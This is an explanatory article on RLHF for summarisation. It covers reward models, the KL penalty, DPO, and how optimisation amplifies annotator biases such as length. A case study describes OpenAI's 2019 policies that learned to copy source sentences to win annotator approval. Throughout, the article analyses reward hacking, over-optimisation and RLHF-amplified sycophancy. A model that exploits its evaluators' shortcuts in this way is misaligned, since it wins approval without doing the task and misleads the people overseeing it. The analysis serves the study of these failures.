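# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and overfitting to annotator preferences in summarisation

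## How summarisers are trained on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to maximise a score learned from human judgements of its outputs. Summarisation was among the first language tasks researchers used it for. Paid annotators compare summaries of the same text and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their picks, and the summariser then learns to write summaries that the second model scores highly. The method depends on annotators preferring good summaries. If they also favour length, copied sentences or a confident tone, the summariser can overfit to those preferences, gaining more approval without summarising any better. Similar annotators who evaluate it will then count the change as progress.

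It can be hard for annotators to judge which of two summaries is better. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), the OpenAI study that set the pattern for later work, reproduces a post from Reddit's wedding-planning forum. The writer's mother left when she was 14. On Friday she is going to look at dresses with her future mother-in-law, and she fears she will break down in tears and cause offence. She is also struggling to get her bridal party together, because her best friend lives out of state and a sister she is not close to expects to be maid of honour. In summary A, she is unsure whether to try on wedding dresses and whether the bridal party can get things done. Summary B is a single sentence, in which she expects to become a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law.

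Four annotators chose A and three chose B. Stiennon and colleagues say that A is inaccurate, because the writer never says she has doubts about trying on dresses, and that B is accurate but misses the essence of the post. They picked this pair from ten disputed ones to show the trade-off, so it is harder to judge than most. They asked annotators to consider six qualities (essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style) and to give more weight to the earlier ones, but set no fixed rule for trading one against another. An annotator who follows that order has some reason to choose A, while a reader who would rather miss the essence of the post than believe something false should choose B, so the vote could have split 4–3 without anyone being careless.

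### Why the field left word overlap

Developers trained earlier summarisers to imitate human-written summaries, called reference summaries. For each text, the model learned to give the reference summary a high probability. Developers then scored the model's output with ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words and word sequences a summary shares with the reference.

Two datasets recur in this literature. CNN/DM pairs news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail with the highlights that editors wrote for the websites. TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") pairs Reddit posts with the short summaries that the posters added. Stiennon and colleagues cut TL;DR from about 3 million posts to 123,169, keeping only those with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). About two thirds of the remaining posts are about relationships.

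An extractive summary copies text from the source, while an abstractive one rephrases it. Copying does very well on news datasets, but simple copying does poorly on Reddit posts. The usual baseline for news is lead-3, the first three sentences of the article.

Comparisons with lead-3 also revealed a weakness in the reference summaries. When Stiennon and colleagues had annotators rate CNN/DM summaries from 1 to 7, lead-3 averaged 6.23 and the editors' highlights averaged 5.54. Lead-3 summaries are about 50% longer, but lead-3 still scored 5.68 after a statistical adjustment for length. The researchers suspected an error and checked 143 of the comparisons themselves. In 20 of them, the annotators had rated lead-3 at least three points higher. Of the 20 reference summaries in those comparisons, 13 left out a key point, often because the editor was writing for someone who had already seen the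 headline, and 10 contained information that was not in the article.

A model that imitates such references learns their faults, and reproducing them raises its ROUGE score. Imitation training also doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a harmless synonym, since both depart from the reference. ROUGE tracks human judgement poorly too. Stiennon and colleagues found that it agreed with annotators on about 57% of pairs sampled from their imitation-trained models, but only about 50%, which is chance level, of pairs from a model trained on human feedback, whose summaries were better.

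Asking people directly which summary they prefer removes the need for a reference summary. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) also note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. The drawback is that whatever annotators happen to like now defines success.

### The training steps

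Training still starts with a model, π₀, that has been trained to imitate reference summaries. It gives a summary y of source text x the probability π₀(y|x). The procedure then has three steps.

First, annotators compare summaries. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons on TL;DR from a workforce of about 80 contractors, according to OpenAI. Before seeing a post, each annotator wrote down what the summaries seemed to mean, which exposes ambiguities that a reader of the post would miss. The annotator then marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confidently. Most pairs went to a single annotator. When several judged the same pair, they agreed 72% of the time, so the data contain a good deal of noise.

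Second, the developers fit a reward model. They take the imitation-trained model and add an output layer that produces one number, r(x, y), for a source text and a summary. They then adjust it to make this loss small, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The formula is based on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the chance that a person prefers one option depends only on the difference between the two options' underlying scores. If the reward model gives both summaries the same score, each has an implied 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.69. If it scores the preferred summary one point higher, the implied chance is 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. If it scores the preferred summary one point lower, the loss is 1.31. To match the 4–3 vote on the wedding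 post, a reward model would have to score A about 0.29 above B, since log(4/3) ≈ 0.29.

The loss depends only on differences between the scores of summaries of the same post. Adding a constant to all of those scores changes nothing, so a reward of 2 has no meaning by itself. The annotator's choice is the only information in the loss. Accuracy and coverage therefore affect the loss only to the extent that they influenced annotators, as does anything else that influenced them.

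Third, the developers train the summariser itself, the policy π, by reinforcement learning. The policy writes a summary, receives a reward for it, and shifts towards summaries that earn more. The reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

The subtracted term grows when the policy writes something to which the starting model assigns a low probability. The average of the log-ratio over the policy's own summaries is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy has moved from the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of writing and keeps its summaries close to the kind used to train the reward model, where the reward model's scores are most trustworthy. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. They used 0.05 for their main runs, and the larger of their two final policies finished 14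 nats from its starting model.

Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without the third step, by sampling N summaries from the starting model and keeping the one with the highest reward. The KL divergence from the starting model is log N − (N − 1)/N nats, which is 1.2 for N = 8 and only 5.2 for N = 512. At equal average reward, Stiennon and colleagues' annotators rated summaries from best-of-N and reinforcement learning about the same, though reinforcement learning had a larger KL divergence. The drawback of best-of-N is that it has to generate N summaries for every one it delivers.

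Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. The penalised objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy gives each summary a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). (The exponential is also why optimisation can turn a slight bias in r into a pronounced one in the policy.) Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, ran this backwards: any policy implies a reward for which it would be the best one, namely β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] plus a term that is the same for all summaries of x and so cancels in a comparison. Putting this implied reward into the pairwise loss gives

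loss = −log σ( β log[π(preferred|x)/π₀(preferred|x)] − β log[π(rejected|x)/π₀(rejected|x)] )

and one can train the policy on the annotators' choices directly. On TL;DR, with GPT-4 as judge, their DPO summaries beat the references about 61% of the time, against 57% for reinforcement learning. DPO removes a network and a training loop, but it learns from the same choices as before, and whatever biases those choices contain pass into the policy in the same way.

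### Three problems under one name

Researchers use "overfitting" for at least three different failures of this procedure, and each needs a different test.

A reward model can overfit in the ordinary statistical sense by memorising its training pairs. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) illustrates this with three options, of which option 1 is truly the best. Suppose the data compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once. With probability 0.27 the single comparison favours option 3, and the loss is then smallest when option 3 scores infinitely far above option 1. A policy trained on those scores will settle on option 3. Held-out comparisons reveal the problem, because the reward model predicts them worse as it memorises more. The usual precaution is to stop training early. Stiennon and colleagues trained for a single pass over their comparisons,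 as did Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), who rebuilt the TL;DR pipeline from scratch with public code in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*.

A policy can also exploit the reward model's errors in predicting annotators' preferences. The reward model may judge ordinary summaries well but give high scores to strange ones that no annotator ever saw, and training leads the policy to produce them. In an example from OpenAI, a 28-year-old asks in a post whether he is too old to take up gymnastics, and the policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The common name for this is over-optimisation, though Stiennon and colleagues write that the policy "eventually overfits". In his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert distinguishes overfitting, where the training data are too narrow, from over-optimisation, where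 training pushes too hard on a stand-in for the real goal. Held-out comparisons of ordinary summaries can miss over-optimisation. Detecting it requires showing the policy's new summaries to annotators, who will readily reject ones like the gymnastics example.

Finally, a policy can exploit the annotators' own errors about quality. If annotators overrate summaries with a confident tone, an accurate reward model will learn to do the same, the policy will write more confidently, and new annotators from the same pool will approve. Neither of the tests just described would detect this. OpenAI reports a similar problem in its earlier work, where annotators often gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought average, which lowered the quality of the trained models.

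A little notation keeps over-optimisation apart from overfitting to annotators. Let r be the reward model's score for a summary, u the annotators' preference for it on the same scale, and q its quality. Then

r − q = (r − u) + (u − q)

The left side is the total gap between what training rewards and what we wanted. The term r − u is the reward model's error about annotators' preferences, and u − q is the annotators' error about quality. The reward model can err, for example, because it memorised training pairs or because it is too small to capture what annotators like. Since comparisons determine only differences in score, the equation is best read as comparing two summaries of the same text.

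In the wedding post example, the vote puts A ahead of B by 0.29 in u. Suppose a reward model puts A ahead by 0.9 and a strict standard of accuracy puts B ahead by 0.5 (both figures are invented). The total error in favour of A is then 1.4, of which 0.61 comes from the reward model and 0.79 from the annotators. If the standard is instead coverage, and it puts A ahead by 0.5, the reward model's share stays at 0.61 but the annotators' share becomes −0.21, meaning they favoured A slightly too little. Whether the same seven votes favour A too much or too little therefore depends on the choice of q.

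Researchers can measure r − u by paying more annotators. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking a high reward-model score against held-out human judgements, among other tests, but this check does not measure u − q if the judgements come from similar annotators. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes a popular experimental design with the same limit. A large "gold" reward model replaces the human annotators so that researchers can measure over-optimisation cheaply. The design treats the gold model's score as correct by definition, so u − q is always zero.

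Measuring u − q requires a standard that does not come from the annotators. Three such standards are in common use, and people can reasonably dispute each.

Expert judgement is the most obvious choice for q. Stiennon and colleagues in effect chose it, since they defined their task as producing summaries that are good "according to our judgments". But on a subset of comparisons, the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, give or take 4 points, which was no more often than annotators agreed with them (77%). Agreement among the researchers rose to about 95% on cases they had discussed. Some of the disagreement therefore came from haste or oversight, though discussion can also lead a group to adopt one person's taste.

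Fact checks compare each statement in a summary with the source. They give firmer answers and would favour B in the wedding pair, but they do so by ignoring everything B leaves out.

Atomic content units (ACUs) are single facts taken from a reference summary and used to check what another summary omits. In the protocol of *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), an annotator breaks the reference into these facts and marks whether each one appears in the summary under test. *PreSumm* (2025) gives the score as the number of matched units divided by the number of units in the reference. Because the questions are narrow, personal taste affects the answers less, and annotators agree with one another more often. The method assumes that the reference contains the right facts, which is doubtful on CNN/DM, where some highlights omitted a key point or added something that was not in the article. In this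 simple form, the score also never falls when text is added to a summary, so it is poorly suited to testing whether annotators favour length too much.

Since 2023, language models have often replaced people as judges of summaries. When Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 which summary better covered the important points, it chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. They reworded the question to ask for concision as well, and kept that wording because GPT-4's choices then came closer to those of human raters. This is a sensible way to build a cheap substitute for annotators, but because the wording was selected to match human judgments, GPT-4's agreement with those judgments is not evidence that they were right.

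## How optimisation amplifies a small annotator bias

Annotators who lean only slightly towards longer summaries can end up with a policy that writes much longer ones, even if the reward model reproduces their preferences perfectly. The cause is the exponential in the formula for the best policy, on which DPO also relies:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

This policy multiplies each summary's probability under the starting model π₀ by a factor that grows exponentially with the summary's reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. A smaller β weakens the penalty and makes the factor grow faster with reward. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof that this policy is the unique optimum. Every other policy scores lower on the penalised objective by β times its KL divergence from the optimum.

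In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that annotators pick summary A over summary B are the exponential of the difference between the two underlying scores. If the reward model matches those scores, full optimisation multiplies the policy's odds of writing A rather than B by the annotators' odds raised to the power 1/β. Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05, which makes the power 20. The 4–3 vote for summary A of the wedding post would multiply the policy's odds of writing A rather than B by (4/3)²⁰, or about 315. Real training only approximates the optimum, so 315 is a rough guide to how strongly optimisation favours A.

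### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and it leaves out much of what happens in real training. Suppose annotators' preference for a summary is

u = q + b·f

where q is quality, f is a feature such as length, and b says how much annotators like that feature. Among the starting model's summaries of a text, q and f are independent and follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variances σq² and σf². The reward model is perfect, so r = u. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, lists the usual technical suspects when RLHF goes wrong: a reward model that cannot fit the preferences, one that overfits its training data, and imperfect optimisation of the policy. None of them is present here. The only error is the annotators' own, b·f.

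Multiplying a normal density by an exponential shifts its mean and leaves its variance alone. For quality, the exponent after training is −q²/(2σq²) + q/β, and completing the square gives a normal distribution centred on σq²/β. The same step for length gives a centre of b·σf²/β. Training therefore has these effects:

- mean quality rises by σq²/β
- mean length rises by b·σf²/β
- the KL divergence from the starting model is (σq² + b²σf²)/(2β²)

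In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) derive the same result for several features at once. They caution that they do not intend such constructions as empirical models of RLHF.

Let b = 0.3, and measure length in standard deviations, so that σf = 1. If two summaries are equally good but one is a standard deviation longer, annotators pick the longer one 57% of the time. This bias is easy to miss, because it would take about 180 such pairs for the expected majority to be two standard errors from an even split.

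Let σq = 0.3 and β = 0.2. Training then raises length by 1.5 standard deviations and quality by 0.45. As a result, 93% of the new summaries are longer than the old average, even though the length bias was barely visible in the annotators' choices. The KL divergence is 2.25 nats, about the same as for best-of-25 sampling and far below the 14 nats of Stiennon and colleagues' larger policy.

Suppose the developers then hire new annotators from the same pool to compare the trained policy's summaries with the starting model's. These annotators will prefer the trained policy's summary about 70% of the time, while annotators who cared only about quality would prefer it about 61% of the time. The evaluation overstates the improvement in quality because half of the 0.9-point rise in u comes from length.

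Suppose the developers had wanted to maximise quality minus the KL penalty. With unbiased annotators, they would have gained 0.225 on that objective. The biased policy has a KL divergence of 1.125 nats from the unbiased one, so by the shortfall formula it scores 0.2 × 1.125 = 0.225 lower, which cancels the entire gain. Quality still rises by 0.45, but the policy has moved twice as far from its starting model, in KL terms, as it needed to for that improvement.

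So far we have assumed that extra length does no harm in itself. If readers want short summaries, each unit of length might lower true value by c, so that v = q − c·f. Training then changes true value by (σq² − c·b·σf²)/β, and does net harm when c·b·σf² > σq², which here means c > 0.3. At c = 0.5, true value falls by 0.3, yet the annotators still prefer the new summaries 70% of the time. A stronger KL penalty would make the fall smaller but could never turn it into a gain, because β affects only the size of the change.

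### When a small bias matters most

The harm threshold depends on σq, which measures how much the candidate summaries of one text differ in quality. In the table, σq varies while b stays at 0.3 and β is adjusted to keep the KL divergence at 2.25 nats.

| Spread of quality (σq) | Rise in quality | Rise in length (standard deviations) | Share of reward gain due to length | Training does harm if a unit of length costs more than |
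|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.03 | 0.6 | 8% | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 50% | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 2.0 | 90% | 0.03 |

The bias has little effect when some candidates are much better than others, because annotators then mostly reward quality. When all the candidates are about equally good, annotators choose between them mostly by length, so training mostly makes summaries longer. The model therefore predicts that a strong summariser will be more affected by the bias than a weak one, since its candidates differ less in quality. This prediction would fail if annotators' preference for length also weakened as summaries improved.

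Random disagreement among annotators is much less dangerous than a shared bias. If some annotators like long summaries and equally many dislike them just as much, their preferences roughly cancel. If annotators make some choices at random, all preference rates move closer to 50% and all differences in reward shrink together. The policy then moves less but in the same direction, much as it would with a larger β.

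Averaging across annotators does not remove a bias they share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider annotators whose judgement shifts when they work under distressing conditions. In one of their illustrations, 20% of the annotations come from people in that state, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of response. This raises the preference for that kind of response across the whole dataset from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits the data exactly then scores it 0.12 higher. Optimising against that reward model at β = 0.05 would multiply the odds of the favoured response by about 11.

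Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis, and the size of any such effect in real RLHF systems is unknown. They also separate two consequences of shared working conditions, correlated answers and the three-point shift. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their answers carry about as much information as those of 48 independent people. The correlation makes the average less certain but doesn't change the shift, which would be there even if every annotator judged independently.

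Collecting more comparisons from the same annotators does not help either. In the worked example, the reward model already matches u exactly, as it would after unlimited data, and u contains the bias. More data would, however, prevent the memorisation in Zhu and colleagues' three-option example. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general version in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They assume unlimited data, an unrestricted reward model, and annotators whose choices fit the Bradley–Terry model. Under these assumptions, the learned reward favours responses with a given trait on average if and only if the annotators' average log-odds favour those responses over ones without it. Their subject is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, but the proof applies to any trait.

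### How a feature comes to earn reward

The example assumed b without explaining its source. In practice, annotators and reward models come to favour irrelevant features in several ways, and a fix for one may not work for another.

An annotator can see at a glance which summary is longer, but has to read the source to find out which one covers it better. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review decades of behavioural research showing that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations are salient. They argue that time pressure encourages snap judgements. Surface wording and the order of presentation can also sway these judgements. They are mainly concerned with questions of value, and they accept that clear differences in quality probably produce stable preferences. Their review is therefore indirect evidence about summarisation, and it is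 strongest for pairs of similar quality, where the table shows that a bias has the most effect.

Relying on a quick check can even be sensible. Suppose that among ordinary summaries longer ones really do tend to be better, by k points of quality per unit of length. A hurried annotator forms a noisy impression s of a summary's quality and can also see its length. If the variables follow normal distributions, the best possible guess at its quality is

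w·s + (1 − w)·k·f

where w runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the impression becomes more reliable. A careful annotator has w = 1 and ignores length. For a hurried one with w = 0.5, and with k = 0.6, the weight on length is 0.3, the same as b in the worked example. On ordinary summaries this annotator is making no mistake, because taking length into account makes the guesses more accurate. The trouble starts when the policy learns to add length without adding content. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which Lambert quotes in its original form: a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control.

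A reward model can learn the same shortcut even if annotators pay no attention to length. If the better summary in the training pairs is usually also the longer one, length helps predict the annotators' choices. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this with a causal diagram. Some properties of a response drive human judgement and others, such as length, do not, but both affect a standard reward model's score. In the notation of the previous section, this error belongs to r − u. Held-out pairs won't reveal it if length and quality are also correlated in those pairs. A better test is to change only the length of a response and see whether its score changes.

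Lamparth and colleagues stress that no amount of this kind of data can determine which reward function is correct, because many different reward functions explain the same comparisons. If length and coverage always rose together in the training pairs, a reward for length would fit as well as a reward for coverage. Pairs in which one rose without the other would distinguish the two rewards, so the variety of the data matters more here than its quantity.

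Annotators may also simply like a feature, such as a polished style. This taste is an input-agnostic preference if they hold it whatever the source document says. Tastes differ between groups of annotators. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Findeis and colleagues (2025), who tested how well a rule of preferring neutral responses to informative ones could reproduce people's choices in two collections of chatbot comparisons. On the pairs where the rule applied, it matched 58.0% of the choices in one collection and 40.8% in the other. The size and even the sign of b can therefore depend on whom the developers ask. Giving annotators more time would reduce the bias from quick checks but not from taste. A taste also may not be an error, since if the summary's readers like polish as much as the annotators do, that preference belongs in q.

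### What changes when the assumptions fail

Independence is the least realistic assumption in the worked example. Long summaries usually contain more of the source, so length and quality tend to rise together. Shapira and colleagues give a formula that needs neither independence nor normality. For any bounded feature f,

change in the mean of f = Cov( f, exp(r/β) ) / E[ exp(r/β) ]

with the covariance and the average both taken over the starting model's summaries. Under a strong penalty this is approximately Cov(f, r)/β. A feature becomes more common, in other words, if it is already more common among the summaries that earn high rewards.

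In the worked example, Cov(f, r) is b·σf², which gives the earlier result. If length and quality are correlated, Cov(f, r) also includes Cov(f, q), and length rises even when b = 0. With a correlation of 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, length rises by 2.25 standard deviations, and 0.75 of that would have happened with unbiased annotators. Longer summaries from a trained policy are therefore not enough to show that annotators overrate length.

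Shapira and colleagues also tested the covariance account on publicly available reward models, using questions in which the user suggests a false answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then compared the average rewards. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made agreement more frequent on those questions and less frequent on the others. The experiment concerned chat assistants, so it supports the mechanism for summarisation but does not measure the size of the effect there.

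Correlations between features also complicate attempts to remove a bias. In the normal model of Lamparth and colleagues, taking one feature out of the reward shifts every feature correlated with it. If longer summaries tend to be more hedged, ceasing to reward length will make the policy sound more confident. They call this reward bias substitution, and they prove that no score computed on a fixed set of existing responses can rule it out in general, even if the score uses the true reward. Checking for it therefore requires examining what the retrained policy writes. The proof constructs four starting models for which every such score is the same. Removing the bias helps with one without strengthening another bias, helps with the second but does strengthen another bias, and fails with the other two.

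Normality matters because it makes extreme errors very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the case where they are more common. Suppose a reward model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t², a heavy-tailed distribution. A policy can then raise its average reward by at least about 1 point if one in a thousand of its summaries has an error above 1,000. This requires only about 0.006 nats of KL divergence, whereas the same gain would require 0.5 nats if the error followed a normal distribution with variance 1. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed error, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence but are no more useful than the starting model, so the KL penalty does not protect against them.

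If the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, they prove the opposite: as the penalty weakens, true value can grow without limit. Their measurements suggest light tails. Rewards from one 7-billion-parameter model, over 16,000 texts sampled from a chat model, were approximately normal. This evidence is indirect because they measured rewards, not errors, and the reward models they examined were built for chat. They also write that independence "seems to be violated in practice". In the worked example, the error is light-tailed, but once length has a cost c, both the error and the true value depend on length, and true value can fall without limit as the penalty weakens.

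Best-of-N sampling is less sensitive to the size of extreme scores. Shapira and colleagues show that it changes the mean of a feature f by N·Cov(f, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the starting model's summaries that score no higher than a given summary. Only a summary's rank matters, so an extremely high score has no more effect than one that narrowly wins, but a summary with an inflated score will still win its batch.

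The effect of reward on the policy is also nonlinear, so averages can be misleading. In a hypothetical case, short summaries all have a reward of 0, and annotators prefer nine out of ten long summaries to a short one 60% of the time. The tenth long summary rambles, and they prefer it only 1% of the time. The average log-odds are about −0.09, so long summaries earn less reward on average, and an extremely strong penalty would make the policy write fewer of them. But the exponential gives the rambling summaries almost no weight. The policy writes more long summaries for any β below about 10. Real values are usually far smaller.

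The effect of length on true value is unlikely to be linear either. One extra sentence may do no harm, but ten defeat the purpose of a summary. If true value is q − 0.1·f² and the other numbers of the worked example stay the same, true value rises as the penalty weakens, reaches a gain of 0.225 at β = 0.2, and then declines. At β = 0.1, where the KL divergence is 9 nats, the gain is zero. With an even weaker penalty, the policy is worse than the starting model, although annotators from the same pool would like its summaries increasingly more.

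## OpenAI's 2019 summarisers that learned to copy

In 2019, OpenAI trained summarisers on annotators' choices, and the resulting models mostly copied sentences from the source. The annotators liked these summaries far better than human-written ones, but the researchers did not. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports both the win rates and the researchers' doubts about them. This is the first clear case in summarisation of a policy that seems to have learned its annotators' tastes at the expense of the task, though it is harder to say how much of the annotators' preference was a mistake.

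The starting model was GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. The researchers gave it an article or a Reddit post followed by "TL;DR:" and let it continue, so the main policies never trained on reference summaries. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, supplied the annotators. They saw four summaries at a time and picked the best, and each main policy used about 60,000 of these choices. With four options, the reward model's loss is

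loss = −log( exp r(x, chosen) / Σᵢ exp r(x, yᵢ) )

where the sum runs over all four summaries. With two options this is the same as the pairwise loss given earlier.

The researchers kept sending the policy's newest summaries to annotators during training and collecting their choices. Answers typically came back within about 30 minutes, according to the accompanying blog post, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times as the data grew. Retraining on new summaries guards against over-optimisation by keeping r − u small, but it does not reduce u − q, because every new batch reflects the same annotators' tastes.

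For the final evaluation, three annotators from Scale compared summaries of each of 1,024 texts, and the majority decided.

| Comparison | TL;DR | CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|
| Policy preferred to the starting GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| Policy preferred to a supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| Policy preferred to reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Policy preferred to lead-3 | 45% | 40% |
| Lead-3 preferred to reference summaries | 97% | 89% |

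The supervised model is GPT-2 fine-tuned to imitate the reference summaries. The policy could have matched lead-3 by always copying the first three sentences, but it lost to lead-3, so it had not fully learned what the annotators liked. The last row involves no trained model, so the reward model's error cannot explain why annotators rejected the references.

### How the copying grew

One post in the TL;DR data begins with a note that it was meant as a YouTube comment, followed by a long description of what a singer's music means to the writer. The policy skipped the note and copied the next four sentences almost word for word. It copied text like this most of the time on Reddit posts and nearly always on news.

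| Model | Sentences copied, TL;DR | Sentences copied, CNN/DM | Accurate summaries, TL;DR | Accurate summaries, CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Policy trained from GPT-2 | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised model | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Policy trained from the supervised model | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

Training multiplied the odds that a sentence was a copy by about 64 on TL;DR and 430 on CNN/DM. The formula for the best policy gives a rough estimate of the preference for copying this required. Ziegler and colleagues scaled rewards to have a standard deviation of 1 across the starting model's summaries, and set β to 0.03 for TL;DR and 0.1 for CNN/DM. If each copied sentence added a fixed amount to the reward, 0.12 standard deviations would have been enough on TL;DR and 0.6 on CNN/DM. Real training stops short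 of the optimum, so the actual amounts were probably larger.

On TL;DR, the policy trained from the supervised model started from almost the same rate of copying as GPT-2, but its odds of copying only doubled, so something other than the starting rate must have mattered. GPT-2's few copied sentences may have tended to appear together in summaries that were entirely copied, which training could then favour. Annotators preferred the policy trained directly from GPT-2, which copied heavily, to the more abstractive one on 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles.

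The policy copied selectively. It began its summary with the first three words of the text for 28% of Reddit posts, but for only 0.2% of posts that began with a filler such as "hi" or "okay". GPT-2 already skipped such openings before any fine-tuning, so Ziegler and colleagues could not conclude that the reward model had learned anything from annotators beyond rewarding copying.

### Accuracy or a shortcut

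The researchers offered two explanations. The first, which is favourable to the annotators, is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The written instructions for TL;DR named only one fault, adding information that isn't in the text, and the news instructions added inaccurate quotation. Copying avoids both faults, and neither set of instructions mentioned it. The supervised model often swapped names or merged sentences into false statements. The researchers judged accuracy themselves on only 30 texts per dataset, but a gap of 26 to 8 is too wide to be chance. GPT-2 occasionally copied, and because those copies were accurate, annotators chose them and training produced more.

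The second explanation is that annotators who want to work fast can check whether a summary copies the source instead of judging its quality. OpenAI stated this as a rule: "if the summary copies, then select it." The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since the researchers didn't report how long annotators took or what reasons they gave. In the abstract, they write only that the models "may be exploiting" simple heuristics.

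The shortcut would have been hard to catch with Scale's quality checks. The company mixed in test questions on which several trusted annotators had agreed, and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. The summaries in these questions came from the starting GPT-2 and few contained copied sentences, so the shortcut would seldom have led to a wrong answer. As the policy changed, its summaries began to look different from those in the test questions, so an attentive freelancer could in principle have recognised the tests. Because trusted annotators set the correct answers, freelancers passed by agreeing with other annotators, whether or not the researchers would have agreed.

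A preference for accuracy explains why annotators chose copied text over summaries from a supervised model that was often wrong. It doesn't explain why they chose it over the human-written reference summaries, if those were accurate too, so Ziegler and colleagues thought they needed the second explanation.

### Were the references simply poor?

That argument depends on the quality of the references. OpenAI stated that the authors found them accurate and better at capturing the overall message. But the accuracy count covered the four models and not the references, and no count of the authors' preferences has been published. The authors had often labelled results themselves during the project, but felt "epistemically uneasy" about reporting the numbers.

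Some of the TL;DR references were bad. The full reference for the post about the singer is "Emma music gud yes very love magic", and most readers would prefer four copied sentences. Length may also have played a part. The researchers cut the policy's summaries, and lead-3, to about 55 to 75 tokens, many times the length of that reference. Length is less of a concern on CNN/DM, where the references average 314 characters, about as long as a summary of 55 to 75 tokens.

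The references on CNN/DM had other faults. Lead-3 still beat them when Stiennon and colleagues used closely trained annotators, and when the researchers checked the cases where it won by a wide margin, they mostly agreed with the annotators. The opening of a news article may also be a good summary. *Facet-Aware Evaluation for Extractive Summarization* (2019) notes that the fourth sentence of many CNN/DM articles is "scroll down for video", and that the three sentences before it often suffice to summarise the whole article. This also helps to explain why annotators preferred lead-3 to the policy by 60% to 40% on news. Both consisted almost entirely of copied sentences, so annotators could hardly have chosen between them by favouring copying.

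Crowd workers sometimes prefer the reference summaries of news articles. In *Leveraging Lead Bias for Zero-shot Abstractive News Summarization* (2019), raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave them the highest scores for readability and relevance. On XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, raters scored the study's models about a point higher for relevance than the lead baseline, which copies the article's opening. Whether annotators prefer a copied opening therefore depends on the dataset and the question they are asked.

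Poor references are thus a good alternative explanation on CNN/DM, and the researchers' argument for a shortcut is weak there but stronger on TL;DR. People seldom open a Reddit post by summarising it, so a 97% preference for the first three sentences is hard to justify by quality, even against careless references. The following year, Stiennon and colleagues' annotators did rate simple extractive baselines poorly on Reddit posts, but by then OpenAI had trained its annotators more closely and filtered the references, and either change could have reversed the result.

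### Disagreement between researchers and annotators

Agreement rates give some evidence that doesn't depend on the references. When choosing the best of four TL;DR summaries, the authors agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. In the main text, their agreement with annotators is 46%, but in an appendix table, 46% is the annotators' agreement with each other, and their agreement with the authors is only 38%. The text's figure for another task differs from the table in the same way, so the table is probably right.

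In that other task, annotators picked the most positive and happy continuation of a story. Suppose authors and annotators all look for the same best option, and anyone who misses it picks one of the other three at random. After subtracting the 25% expected by chance from each figure, agreement between an author and an annotator should be the geometric mean of the agreement within each group. In the table, authors agree with each other on 62% of the story questions and annotators on 38%. This formula predicts 47% agreement between the groups, and the measured figure is 44%. For TL;DR it predicts about 52%, well above the measured 38% (±5 points).

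Random slips can therefore explain the story data but not the summary data. On summaries, the annotators seem to have shared a standard that differed from the authors', though not necessarily a worse one. The estimate is rough because it comes from 100 questions per task and two authors' answers. The summaries came from the starting GPT-2, which copied little, so the difference in standards probably went beyond copying.

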